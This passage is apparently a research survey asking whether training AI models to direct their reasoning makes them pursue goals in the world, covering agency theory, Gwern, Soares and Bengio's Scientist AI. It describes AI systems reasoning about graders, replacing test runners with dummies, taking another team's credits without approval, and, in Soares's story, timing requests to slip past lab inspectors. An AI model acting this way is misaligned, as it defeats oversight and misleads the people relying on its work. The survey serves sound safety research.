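Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency involves choices like this. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. Each condition, they say, depends on a frame of reference that the observer has to choose:

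- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Likewise, one can treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents depends on which variables the investigator puts into the causal model.
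- **Goals.** One can describe even a rock as "aiming" to roll downhill, so observers need some principle for ruling out trivial goals.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs. It doesn't adapt in the sense that it always treats the same input the same way.

Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose between frames. One option they mention, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts and explains what the system does. The essayist Gwern Branwen likewise denies there is a hard boundary between an AI's inner and outer actions.

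Some answers can still be better than others, even if they depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether one measures from the seat or the platform, but everyone agrees on whether the train crashes. Similarly, two researchers could disagree about whether a reasoning token is an act on the model's environment because only one of them counts the text as part of the agent. They could still agree on whether the model will delete a file, and whether it would do so if deleting files had a different result. Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for the claim that inner and outer agency differ by nature than for predictions like these.

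### The written chain of thought

When the solver writes 93² − 8,633 = 16 on paper, the paper is outside the solver on most views. A model's chain of thought looks similar but plays a larger role. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare it to a whiteboard. Someone in a room has to solve a problem on the board, but every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they came in. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word.

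People use notes to supplement their memory, but the person in the room has only the board to carry progress from one interval to the next. A language model likewise has only the text to carry its progress between tokens. Models do save some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute all of these from the text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, similarly compares a model with a chain of thought to a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, except that the model's state is text.

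The parity principle applies here if it applies to anything, because the text does for the model what short-term memory does for the solver. The model can't carry on a long calculation without the text.

The main reason to call the text external is that other people can read and change it, but that seems the wrong criterion. Bogdan and colleagues could remove a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, which nobody can do to a silent thought. But if surgeons learned to read and edit a patient's memories, the memories would still be the patient's. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also points out that the model continues from the stored sequence of tokens and does not read the characters on the user's screen. The stored tokens are therefore part of the process that produces the reasoning, whereas the display could be switched off without changing it.

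Readers may also misunderstand a model's written reasoning. Mosh Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes a list of numbers, each from the ones before. The correct list begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program could instead store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracting 10 whenever it reads a number and adding 10 whenever it writes one. It would work equally well, but its record would mislead anyone who didn't know about the added 10. They suggest that a model might similarly use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else, though they don't show that any particular phrase works this way. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, replacing a plan with a sentence of a different meaning often changed the answer, so the ordinary meaning of the text is at least a rough guide to its effects.

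On balance, the stored text counts as part of the reasoner because of its role in the reasoning. But not every token in it is an inner action. A model might write "I have checked this carefully" because raters tend to trust answers that include such a sentence. It would then be acting on the raters, even though it also reads the sentence before it continues. Writing the same sentence could be an inner action if the model did so only to keep track of which steps it had finished.

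### Where text becomes a command

In systems that use tools, text starts to change other things at a definite point. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes these systems as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is a language model, which only writes text. The runtime is ordinary software that finds commands in the text, carries them out and adds the results to what the model reads next. If the model writes "delete the old files" in its reasoning, nothing happens to the files, but the runtime deletes them if the model writes the same instruction in the format of a command.

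The paper takes the name from Descartes's separation of mind and body but makes no claim about minds. Developers can record what crosses this boundary, forbid certain commands or run them in isolation. It is much more practical for limiting direct damage than a boundary that depends on a model's reasons.

Separating text from commands doesn't separate thinking from acting on the world. A model that calls a calculator to multiply 89 by 97 issues a command purely to improve its reasoning, like a Tetris player turning a piece to see where it fits. A model with no tools can still affect the world by giving advice that shapes what people believe and which options they consider.

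The runtime also does some of the thinking, since it often determines what the system remembers, whether the system tries again after a failure and when it stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that this is an unusual case for the debate about extended minds. The notebook in Clark and Chalmers's argument aided someone who could already think and choose, whereas engineers have placed these systems' memory and part of their choosing outside the model. Some of the cognitive agency therefore belongs to the runtime, as some did to the probes that ended reasoning early.

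This arrangement is changing as companies train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. The models learn which tool to use, how to recover from errors and when to finish. The runtime may still carry out the commands, but the model now makes some of the control decisions that engineers once built into the runtime.

### Using a vague boundary

A vague boundary can still separate cases that differ in important ways. A model that factors numbers on a sealed computer and gets its score from a program is clearly just thinking. An agent that writes sales emails and receives a reward for each reply is clearly acting on the world. An assistant that reasons privately about how to phrase bad news falls in between, because it is thinking, but about how a person will react.

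Experimenters could test which outer effects, if any, influence the reasoning in such cases by keeping the problem and the scoring the same while changing only what will happen in the world. For example, they could tell a model that the factors of 8,633 are the combination to a safe that someone plans to rob. A system that aimed only at the right answer would factor the number as usual. If the model gave wrong factors to keep the safe shut, an outer effect would be part of the reason for its answer.

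Extra checking is harder to interpret. A model that checks more when a mistake would ruin an expensive experiment could be trying to protect the experiment, or it may have learned to aim for accuracy whenever high stakes are mentioned. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling the model that only a wrong answer would save the experiment.

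## Whether learning to steer thought leads to steering the world

A model that factors numbers on a sealed computer acts only on its own reasoning. But training that improves its control over that reasoning might lead it to try to control other things. The usual argument is that the same mechanism produces both kinds of control, so training one also strengthens the other.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

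The argument began as a reply to a safety proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool reports the result, whereas an agent carries out the action.

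In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicts that people will abandon tool AIs, partly for commercial reasons. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision a trading program makes, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed, so the firm has a reason to remove the human. Gwern also claims, based on three premises, that agents will be better at thinking.

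A program draws better conclusions if it chooses what to compute. Suppose it has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 by testing whether points lie above or below it. If the points arrive at random, the program needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose the points, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because they narrow the range to 1/1,024, which is less than 0.001. In general, for simple problems like this, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern describes similar benefits when neural networks choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing.

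Gwern's next premise is that the methods used to learn these choices can also be used to learn outward actions. REINFORCE, the simple rule for changing the probabilities of a model's tokens, can also teach a network when to look something up in an external memory. YouTube has used it to choose recommendations while accounting for how each video affects what people watch later. In both cases, the algorithm makes an output more probable if reward follows.

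The remaining premise is that an agent can always imitate a tool by only reporting its answers, so its options include everything a tool can do. Adding options can't make the best one worse. The best agent therefore does at least as well as the best tool, and does better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

These premises are plausible, but they don't show that a good thinker will have goals about external states. The program that queries midpoints controls its own learning very well, and nothing outside the problem would help it. YouTube's system learned to influence people because YouTube let it choose what they saw and rewarded it for the results. The same algorithm would have learned only to pick points if that had been its task. The comparison between agents and tools is about the best performance possible, so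 it doesn't show what either would aim at. For factoring 8,633, where acting on the world hardly helps, the two should do about equally well.

AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that is one of Gwern's own examples, first learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. It gained a great deal from choosing actions and learning from their results, but all those actions were moves on a Go board.

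### Selecting thoughts by their value

Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain that describes the shared mechanism in more detail. One part of the brain produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some candy. Other circuits predict its results, such as a sweet taste. Genetically fixed circuits combine these predictions with information about states such as hunger and pain to give the thought a valence, an overall rating of how good or bad it is. A thought with a high valence persists, calls up related thoughts and can start to control the muscles. One with a very low valence disappears, and another takes its place.

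Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave when it reaches a fork in the kelp. It thinks of turning right to a reef where it often feeds. If this thought has a higher valence than the plan to go home, the thought persists and the fish turns right. Otherwise, the fish returns to its old plan. A solver who considers squares and then drops trial division would be doing much the same thing, except that the thought that persists leads to more thoughts instead of movement.

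Valence doesn't determine everything in this model, because learning to predict sensory input limits which thoughts are possible. Learning from reward selects among those that remain. For example, a person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but can't think that they are seeing one. This fits well with Hieronymi's distinction, since a prize can make the solver try squares but can't make them believe that 8,633 is prime.

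Under this model, prediction alone might not produce new ideas, because predictive learning lets a thinker anticipate what is likely to come next but not judge which of many possible thoughts is worth pursuing. Someone looking for a new proof has to try an approach, recognise that it isn't working and try another, which requires evaluating thoughts as well as producing them. Byrnes came to believe that human-level AI probably requires reinforcement learning as well as predictive learning, though he acknowledges in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that others disagree.

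Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument about science. According to The Decoder, he says that discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, and that purely generative AI mainly lacks the evaluation step. The best current models don't show whether he is right, because companies train them with reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

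If Byrnes and Sutton are right, an AI that does original research needs something that evaluates its thoughts. Whether it also has goals in the world depends on what it evaluates them for. In an animal, the evaluations ultimately depend on things like food and injury, so they concern the world from the start. A system whose only reward was for valid proofs could use the same mechanism to choose between lemmas. Proposals for non-agentic AI, such as Scientist AI, depend on a system being able to control its thought without having goals in the world. The shared mechanism makes it easier to give such a system those goals, since a developer would only have to change the available actions and the reward.

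### How harmless steps can combine into deception

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that useful habits of thought can combine into a harmful strategy. He doubted that developers could make an AI honest just by training it to avoid deceptive thoughts. If deceiving people would help the AI reach its goals, its general problem-solving skill may lead it to deceive them anyway.

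Soares imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its training has given it a mechanism that blocks thoughts about deceiving the staff. The AI notices that longer lists of instructions bring longer delays, and its data suggest that its latest list has more than a 1% chance of tying up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually happen because the staff inspect long lists and sometimes discard them.

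The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but a mechanism for blocking deceptive thoughts keeps stopping it because its thoughts come too close to ways of evading inspection. Another part of the AI, which looks for stalled work, notices this and tries a technique that has worked on other problems: translating the question into an abstract form and solving that instead. It represents the laboratory as a network that includes each member of staff and how carefully they check. By searching this network, the AI finds that it should send a dozen or so small requests first and then submit the long list on a particular weekday. The AI now has a plan for getting past the inspectors, and the mechanism never recognised any of its thoughts as deceptive.

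Any good problem-solver looks for patterns, notices when a line of thought has stalled and restates the problem in a different form. Soares describes his story as fanciful and far too specific, but he argues that developers can't train these habits away without making the AI much worse at thinking.

The story explains how control over thought could help an AI carry out a plan its developers would reject, but it assumes that the AI has a goal in the world. The AI wants the experiments done, and the staff are in its way. A commenter objected that the AI was using all its intelligence for the experiments and none to be helpful and honest. If it also had a strong desire to be honest, it could use the same skills to notice that a plan was becoming deceptive.

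Soares says one solution would be to build an AI with goals that deception would not actually advance. Proving a theorem seems to be such a goal, since a proof can be valid without anyone being deceived. But some change in the world might still help with almost any problem, including proving a theorem.

### Why cheaper thinking is worth having

More computing power would help with almost any problem. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each question it answers correctly and loses 0.05 points for each check, which guarantees a correct answer. On half the questions, its best guess has a 0.6 probability of being right, so it should check. On the other half, the probability is 0.97, so it should answer without checking. If the penalty for a check were only 0.01 points, it should check every time.

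| | Expected score when a check costs 0.05 | Expected score when a check costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard questions | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 50 × 0.99 = 49.5 |
| 50 easy questions | 50 × 0.97 = 48.5 | 50 × 0.99 = 49.5 |
| Total | 96 | 99 |

Reducing the cost of a check from 0.05 to 0.01 is therefore worth 3 points to a system that maximises reward minus cost. A quicker method of multiplying might achieve this, and so might a faster processor that belongs to someone else. In this calculation, the two differ only in what it takes to obtain them. Gwern quotes a similar concern from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a program planning how to search for a solution might plan to begin by acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it.

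This incentive exists only if the act reduces something the system is actually penalized for. A faster processor doesn't help if a grader deducts points for each token, but it does if the deduction is for time. Designers sometimes create the incentive by penalizing each step of computation, because, as Gwern notes, a network trained only to reduce errors would compute for as long as it could on every problem. DeepSeek did not penalize R1-Zero for longer responses, but a cap on response length can also make extra computing power useful, since a model may reach the cap before it finds the answer.

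The benefit also has to count towards the system's reward. Faster checks add 3 points over 100 questions, but at most 0.04 on a single question. If training scores each question separately, and getting a processor takes time worth 1 point, getting one lowers the score on the current question. Training would then discourage it, even though the processor would help with later questions.

Finally, the system must be able to perform the act, and must either understand what the act would achieve or have come across it during training. A program that can only output whole numbers can't order a processor, however useful one would be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related criticism of the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off, arguing that both the informal and the formal arguments for it require substantial further assumptions and evidence.

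An AI agent with access to a network of computers and a deadline for a long project could meet all these conditions, even if the project was in pure mathematics. It could then have a reason to act on the world without caring about the world for its own sake. But training it to reason well would only partly explain this, because its developers would also have given it access to the computers and a task long enough for the extra power to be useful.

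### Chess and theorem-proving programs

Chess programs have controlled their own searches for decades. They examine promising lines in more depth, abandon others and decide when to stop and move. Karnofsky included one, Rybka, in his list of tools. A chess program would win more games if it had a faster computer or a distracted opponent, but ordinary chess programs do nothing to bring about either. Theorem-proving programs also search through enormous numbers of possible steps and backtrack from dead ends, and they do nothing except look for the proof.

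Traditional chess programs are good counterexamples to the claim that controlling a search well automatically produces goals about the world. But they are weaker evidence about reasoning models, because they represent only positions and moves. They can't represent buying a processor, so it is unsurprising that they never try to get one.

A language model that does mathematics has also learned about computers, graders and people from its pretraining text, and it can act on that knowledge if a company gives it tools. Chess programs show that a system can search skilfully without having goals about the world, but they don't show that a system that knows much more would also lack such goals. Researchers have to test models that have this knowledge to find out.

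### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI described how its reasoning model o3 changed during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage of training included no such tests. It also wrote more about how tasks might be graded or monitored, even in a test where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Its behaviour also changed, and it more often searched the available files for a grader it assumed was there.

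Some of this reasoning depended on incentives. In one test, o3 was told that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and it wrote more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. This increase did not occur when a score below the threshold would block deployment instead. o3 therefore seems to have been responding to the consequences of its score, and not just to words such as "evaluation".

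Its actions changed less consistently. In a test where o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its answers to a survey, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down with no significant net change. In many of the other tests, the rate rose or stayed about as high. OpenAI doesn't say that the training tasks were all closed problems, so the results can't show what training on mathematics alone would do.

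*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a related change during capabilities training, in which a model came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. A model that reasons about its grader is considering something beyond the problem itself, but it may be doing so only to score well on that problem, not to bring about any lasting change in the world.

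### What models learn from cheating

Training models on exploitable tasks shows more clearly how far such behaviour spreads. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, without telling them how to cheat. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

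Both models then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a test involving the chess program Stockfish, which can itself choose only legal moves. Another task resembles the calculation about checks that take fewer resources, because a model could speed up its computations by taking more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated more on this task as training went on, but mostly by doing long calculations before the timer started, which reduced the measured time without the model acquiring anything.

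Cheating did not lead to broader misalignment. In six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, both models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test it had also failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. On new tasks, the models often tried one trick and gave up, whereas a system determined to get reward by any means would be expected to keep trying. However, nearly all the training was in software engineering, and longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general drive.

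Other experiments have found wider effects. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with four openly available models. They gave some models a prompt that described the possible cheats and said not to use them. Others learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents, and some had both the documents and the prompt.

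Models often learned to cheat, but misalignment appeared only in some runs and some tests. In the most misaligned run, Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained with both the documents and the prompt. It behaved badly in 71% of trials of a test about framing a colleague but gave misaligned answers to only 10.5% of questions about alignment. The results are harder to interpret because the invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began.

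For comparison, Golechha and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. The small Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment here too, which made it harder to attribute the misalignment to cheating. The drift is weak evidence that training on honest coding can have unwanted side effects, but it is too small and isolated to support the claim that learning to reason creates goals in the world.

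### Reasoning training and harmful requests

Training on mathematics can make models less safe in another way. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on three sets of mathematics problems became more misaligned in most cases, and the effect was generally larger when the problems were harder. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a model's score for harmful responses rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after training in reasoning. Safety training then made the model safer again but reduced its average reasoning accuracy by about 7% or 31%, depending on the safety data.

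These results concern how models respond to harmful requests. A model that gives dangerous instructions when asked may only have lost its habit of refusing. That is a serious fault, but the person asking supplies the goal. It also differs from taking computing power nobody offered in order to finish a proof.

### Shortcuts that are useful

A better test of world-directed behaviour is whether a model takes an action more often when the action is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of money, and the model could either scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

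The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Whether they took one depended strongly on what it would achieve. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it would help with the task and about 0.5% if it would not. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure could work and 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

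This comparison isolates the usefulness of an outward action better than most because it varies usefulness while keeping permission the same. It is good evidence that some models' actions are sensitive to consequences outside their reasoning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that it doesn't show strategic planning against users. In most of the cases they reviewed, the model had tried the official procedure first and linked the shortcut to the assigned task in what it wrote.

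The models also differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each. When the budget task's official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Capable models can therefore avoid taking a useful shortcut, at least in tasks like these. But the experiment did not compare training methods, so it can't show whether learning to reason made any of the models more likely to take shortcuts.

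### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model by reinforcement learning only on closed problems, such as mathematics with automatically checked answers, and then tested whether it became more inclined to act on the world. This experiment would be the most useful one for assessing the argument. Existing studies train on exploitable code or a mixture of tasks, test responses to harmful requests, or compare finished models with different training histories.

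Researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, without tools, and train a second to copy text from the same problems, a control condition that *When Thinking Backfires* describes. Both copies would then need the same brief training in using tools before being tested on tasks like those in *Instrumental Choices*. The copy trained on mathematics might take more shortcuts just because it was better at finding them, so the instructions should describe each shortcut and what it would achieve. If that copy still took more of the useful shortcuts but no more of the useless ones, learning to steer its reasoning would have made it more willing to steer things outside its reasoning.

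## Systems designed to direct their thinking without goals in the world

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that can think through hard questions but has no goals in the world. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. He avoids reinforcement learning because it trains a system to achieve goals. His design is the most developed attempt to let a system control its reasoning without giving it agency over the outside world.

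### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and his colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that agency has three pillars, each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes these as affordances, the actions available to a system; goal-directedness, the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to act accordingly; and intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning. A weighing scale has few affordances because it can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs all three pillars to cause a catastrophe by itself, so they want the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and as little goal-directedness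 as possible.

On this account, having a goal means favouring one outcome where another choice was equally open. A chess engine favours winning, though its designers could have built one that tries to lose. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, because the data determine which probabilities are correct. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats, and a classifier can't tell which ones. If its penalty is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, it learns to give each photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a cat. If its designers double the penalty on photographs of cats, it learns to give 0.67. The second classifier has a preference because its designers chose to give cats more weight.

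Choosing what to think about next doesn't fit neatly under one pillar. Fornasiere and colleagues put having a wide range of possible thoughts under intelligence. But a solver who switches from trial division to trying squares also has options and prefers one of them. Their definition of goal-directedness excludes this preference only because it isn't about the environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a goal requires a persistent state that tracks what the system has chosen to pursue. A chain of thought can be such a state, since the words "try squares instead" stay in the text and shape what follows. A system that directs its own thinking therefore has at least temporary goals, and the design has to prevent them from becoming goals about the world.

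### Predictor, Explainer and Scaffold

The main component of the Scientist AI is the Predictor. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Language models instead compute probabilities for the next token. If enough people wrote that the Earth is flat, a model could learn to continue a text with that claim, whether or not it was true.

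To avoid this, LawZero labels each item in the training data as a factual statement or a communication act. Proved theorems, direct measurements and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said, along with who said it and where. For example, Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but it is a fact that he wrote it. Whether he was right is treated as a latent variable, which is not given directly in the data and which the Predictor has to estimate.

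There are few verified facts about subjects such as politics. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the verified facts mainly teach the system a way to phrase claims about reality, which people can then use to ask about anything. If this works badly in some field, he expects the Predictor to give uncertain answers there rather than wrong ones. That is a hope about how the system will generalize, and the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, thought this generalization could also fail completely.

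*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the technical paper by Bengio's team, also describes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to score. If the question is whether 8,633 is 89 × 97, the Explainer might propose first that 8,633 is a difference of two squares, and then that 93² − 8,633 = 16. The Predictor would give each statement a probability before judging the factorization. The result resembles a chain of thought in which a neutral judge rates every line. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the estimator, and compare them to a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier. Occasional misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator are acceptable, provided that the estimator assesses them neutrally.

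Ordinary code called the Scaffold surrounds both parts and selects which queries to run and which outputs to release. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely its release is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm would be if the system released nothing. The first estimate is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the Scaffold withholds the prediction.

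### One forecast under two kinds of training

The design relies most on consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what the system's outputs cause once people use them. The effect of this training is clearest when a forecast can influence events.

Suppose depositors trust a model's forecasts about their bank. If the model gives the bank less than a 50% chance of failing this month, they leave their money there and the bank has a 30% chance of failing. If the model gives a higher figure, they rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of either 30% or 90% therefore becomes correct when the model publishes it.

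Now suppose the trainers reward the model for its final answer. They wait until the end of the month and apply the logarithmic penalty to the probability it gave to what happened. The expected penalties are:

forecast of 0.3: −0.3 × ln 0.3 − 0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.61

forecast of 0.9: −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.33

Nobody rewarded the model for harming the bank, but it does better by publishing 0.9 and starting a run, because a run makes the bank easier to predict.

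Under consequence-invariant training, trainers can use the same penalty, but only on records that already exist. The Predictor might see a bank's accounts from 2008 and estimate the probability that the bank failed in 2009. If the bank did fail, an estimate of 0.3 brings a penalty of 1.20, and an estimate of 0.9 a penalty of 0.11. Nothing the Predictor outputs can change what happened to the bank, so it can reduce its penalties only by interpreting the evidence better.

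Someone still has to decide what to publish about the bank that exists now. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the Predictor conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 0.3. They admit that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If several forecasts would each prove correct, they suggest choosing by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as taking the forecast that commits least about the future. Here that is 0.3, which is closer to 0.5. But if the calm forecast were 0.05 and the alarming one 0.6, the rule would select 0.6, and publishing it would start the run. The check on release has to catch such cases, because a forecast chosen without regard to its consequences can still do harm.

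The contrast is smaller for factoring 8,633. When a program grades a reasoning model's answer, the reward doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the factors. This training is close to consequence-invariant if the whole response counts as one output, but not if each token counts as an output, because the algorithm reinforces reasoning tokens for what they lead to later in the response. Fornasiere and colleagues avoid this for the estimator by requiring a signal that reflects only the accuracy of its answer to the current query.

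### Where the decisions about thinking are made

The Predictor has almost no cognitive agency, because it doesn't choose its queries or decide when to check or stop. In Hieronymi's terms, it comes close to having only evaluative control. Another part of the system has to direct the inquiry.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts any agency that creative thought requires in the Scaffold, whose code people can audit. For instance, a programmer could write rules that anyone could read and change: request ten explanations, discard any with a probability below 0.1, and stop once an answer's probability passes 0.95.

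Rules like these can determine when a system should keep looking but not where, because no programmer can list in advance which method suits every problem. The idea of trying squares would have to come from the Explainer, which learned it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this by having the generator direct attention to relevant features of the world. The cognitive agency is therefore split between readable code and a network that people mostly can't interpret.

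The technical paper also allows a learned component to select tool calls, provided that its success is defined as better prediction. This component would learn to use a calculator on 89 × 97 if doing so tended to improve the Predictor's estimates, and to avoid it otherwise. That makes it goal-directed in the ordinary sense. It would also meet Butlin's condition for minimal agency if its learning took account of how one call makes a later one useful. The Scientist AI as a whole therefore still includes goal-directed action, with accuracy as the goal.

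### Whether accuracy is a safe thing to want

Bengio thinks it is dangerous to give a system the goal of being accurate in the future. A system rewarded for the accuracy of all its future predictions could lie now so that people give it more computing power later. It could also make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting humans to kill each other. He thinks earlier researchers were wrong to assume that a question-answering AI had to learn this way.

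Fitting old records removes most of these incentives, because nothing a system does now can change whether a bank failed in 2009. But more computing power would still help it explain the records. Actions that improve a prediction can also have side effects. To estimate whether the bank failed, a component could search an archive or email the bank's former staff, and if both helped, training would reinforce both. A component that has only a calculator can't email anyone. Accuracy about the past is therefore a safe goal only for a system whose tools are safe, so the design must limit affordances as well as the goal.

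A component that seeks better predictions is also in some tension with LawZero's description of the system. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories explain all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI averages them and has no drive to find out which is right. For example, if one theory gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%, the system answers 50%. But a component rewarded for better predictions would have a reason to look for evidence that separates the theories, at least where its tools allow it. Perhaps LawZero means only that the system won't intervene in the world to get such evidence, but then the limit comes from its tools rather than from the absence of a drive to find out.

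### The safety bound

Bengio's team has also derived an upper bound on the probability that training produces what the technical paper calls a dangerous Predictor. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, if a harmful feat is so difficult that an untrained network with random weights could manage it only by extraordinary luck, the feat should remain extremely improbable after training.

Intuitively, pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. If a plan required 50 correct yes-or-no choices, a system choosing at random would succeed less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Consequence-invariant training never rewards this coordination. Bengio adds that the network could behave harmfully only by departing from the ideal predictor, which favours simple hypotheses that fit the data, and that training penalizes such departures.

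The guarantee holds only if developers train the network from scratch, keep every training signal free of information about consequences, inject noise into the training updates and include the guardrail that checks for harm. The argument that the Predictor will be accurate depends on further assumptions about engineering, generalization and what statements mean. Bengio says that fine-tuning an existing model would void the guarantee, and that early versions of the system probably won't meet the conditions for it.

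Even when the conditions hold, the bound makes harm very unlikely rather than impossible. It covers only harm that the AI does of its own accord, not harm by people who use the system to hurt others or who remove the guardrail. LawZero also says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

### Goals that training never rewarded

The weakest point of the calculation may be its assumption that the 50 choices are independent of anything the network learns. To predict what a fraudster will do next, the Predictor has to work out what would serve the fraudster's aims. After enough training, it can plan, at least on behalf of the people it models. It might then need far fewer lucky accidents than a random network to acquire an aim of its own.

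*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a related property, consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind predictor never takes into account how its predictions will affect what it is predicting. According to the paper, this is hard to define because predictions can influence events through so many channels, and ordinary training probably wouldn't reliably favour it. Consequence-invariant training doesn't guarantee that the finished predictor will be consequence-blind.

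In a comment about the 2025 paper on the forum LessWrong, Raymond D suggests another way a system could develop goals, even if it starts with no hidden aim. A powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and wherever its model of the world is wrong, the result could be something equivalent to a persistent goal.

Bengio replies that training penalizes departures from the ideal predictor, but this works only for departures that appear in training. A Predictor could be honest about every old record and shade its forecasts only when it recognises that depositors will act on them. It would receive the same penalties as an honest Predictor, so training would neither favor it nor correct it. Byrnes hoped that predictors without such tendencies would be simpler, and the safety bound likewise relies on dangerous ones being rare. They would have to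 be rare among networks that already predict well, which is harder to estimate than their rarity among random networks.

As a second safeguard, Fornasiere and colleagues require the generator to state causal claims in words that people can inspect, which they expect will make hidden preferences harder to conceal. That should help, but research on chains of thought has found that the written steps don't always show what determined the answer.

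### Rating chess moves and playing them

Raymond D's main objection is that whether a system is an agent or a predictor can depend only on what people call its outputs. He could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and the same network would become a chess player as soon as someone called its outputs moves.

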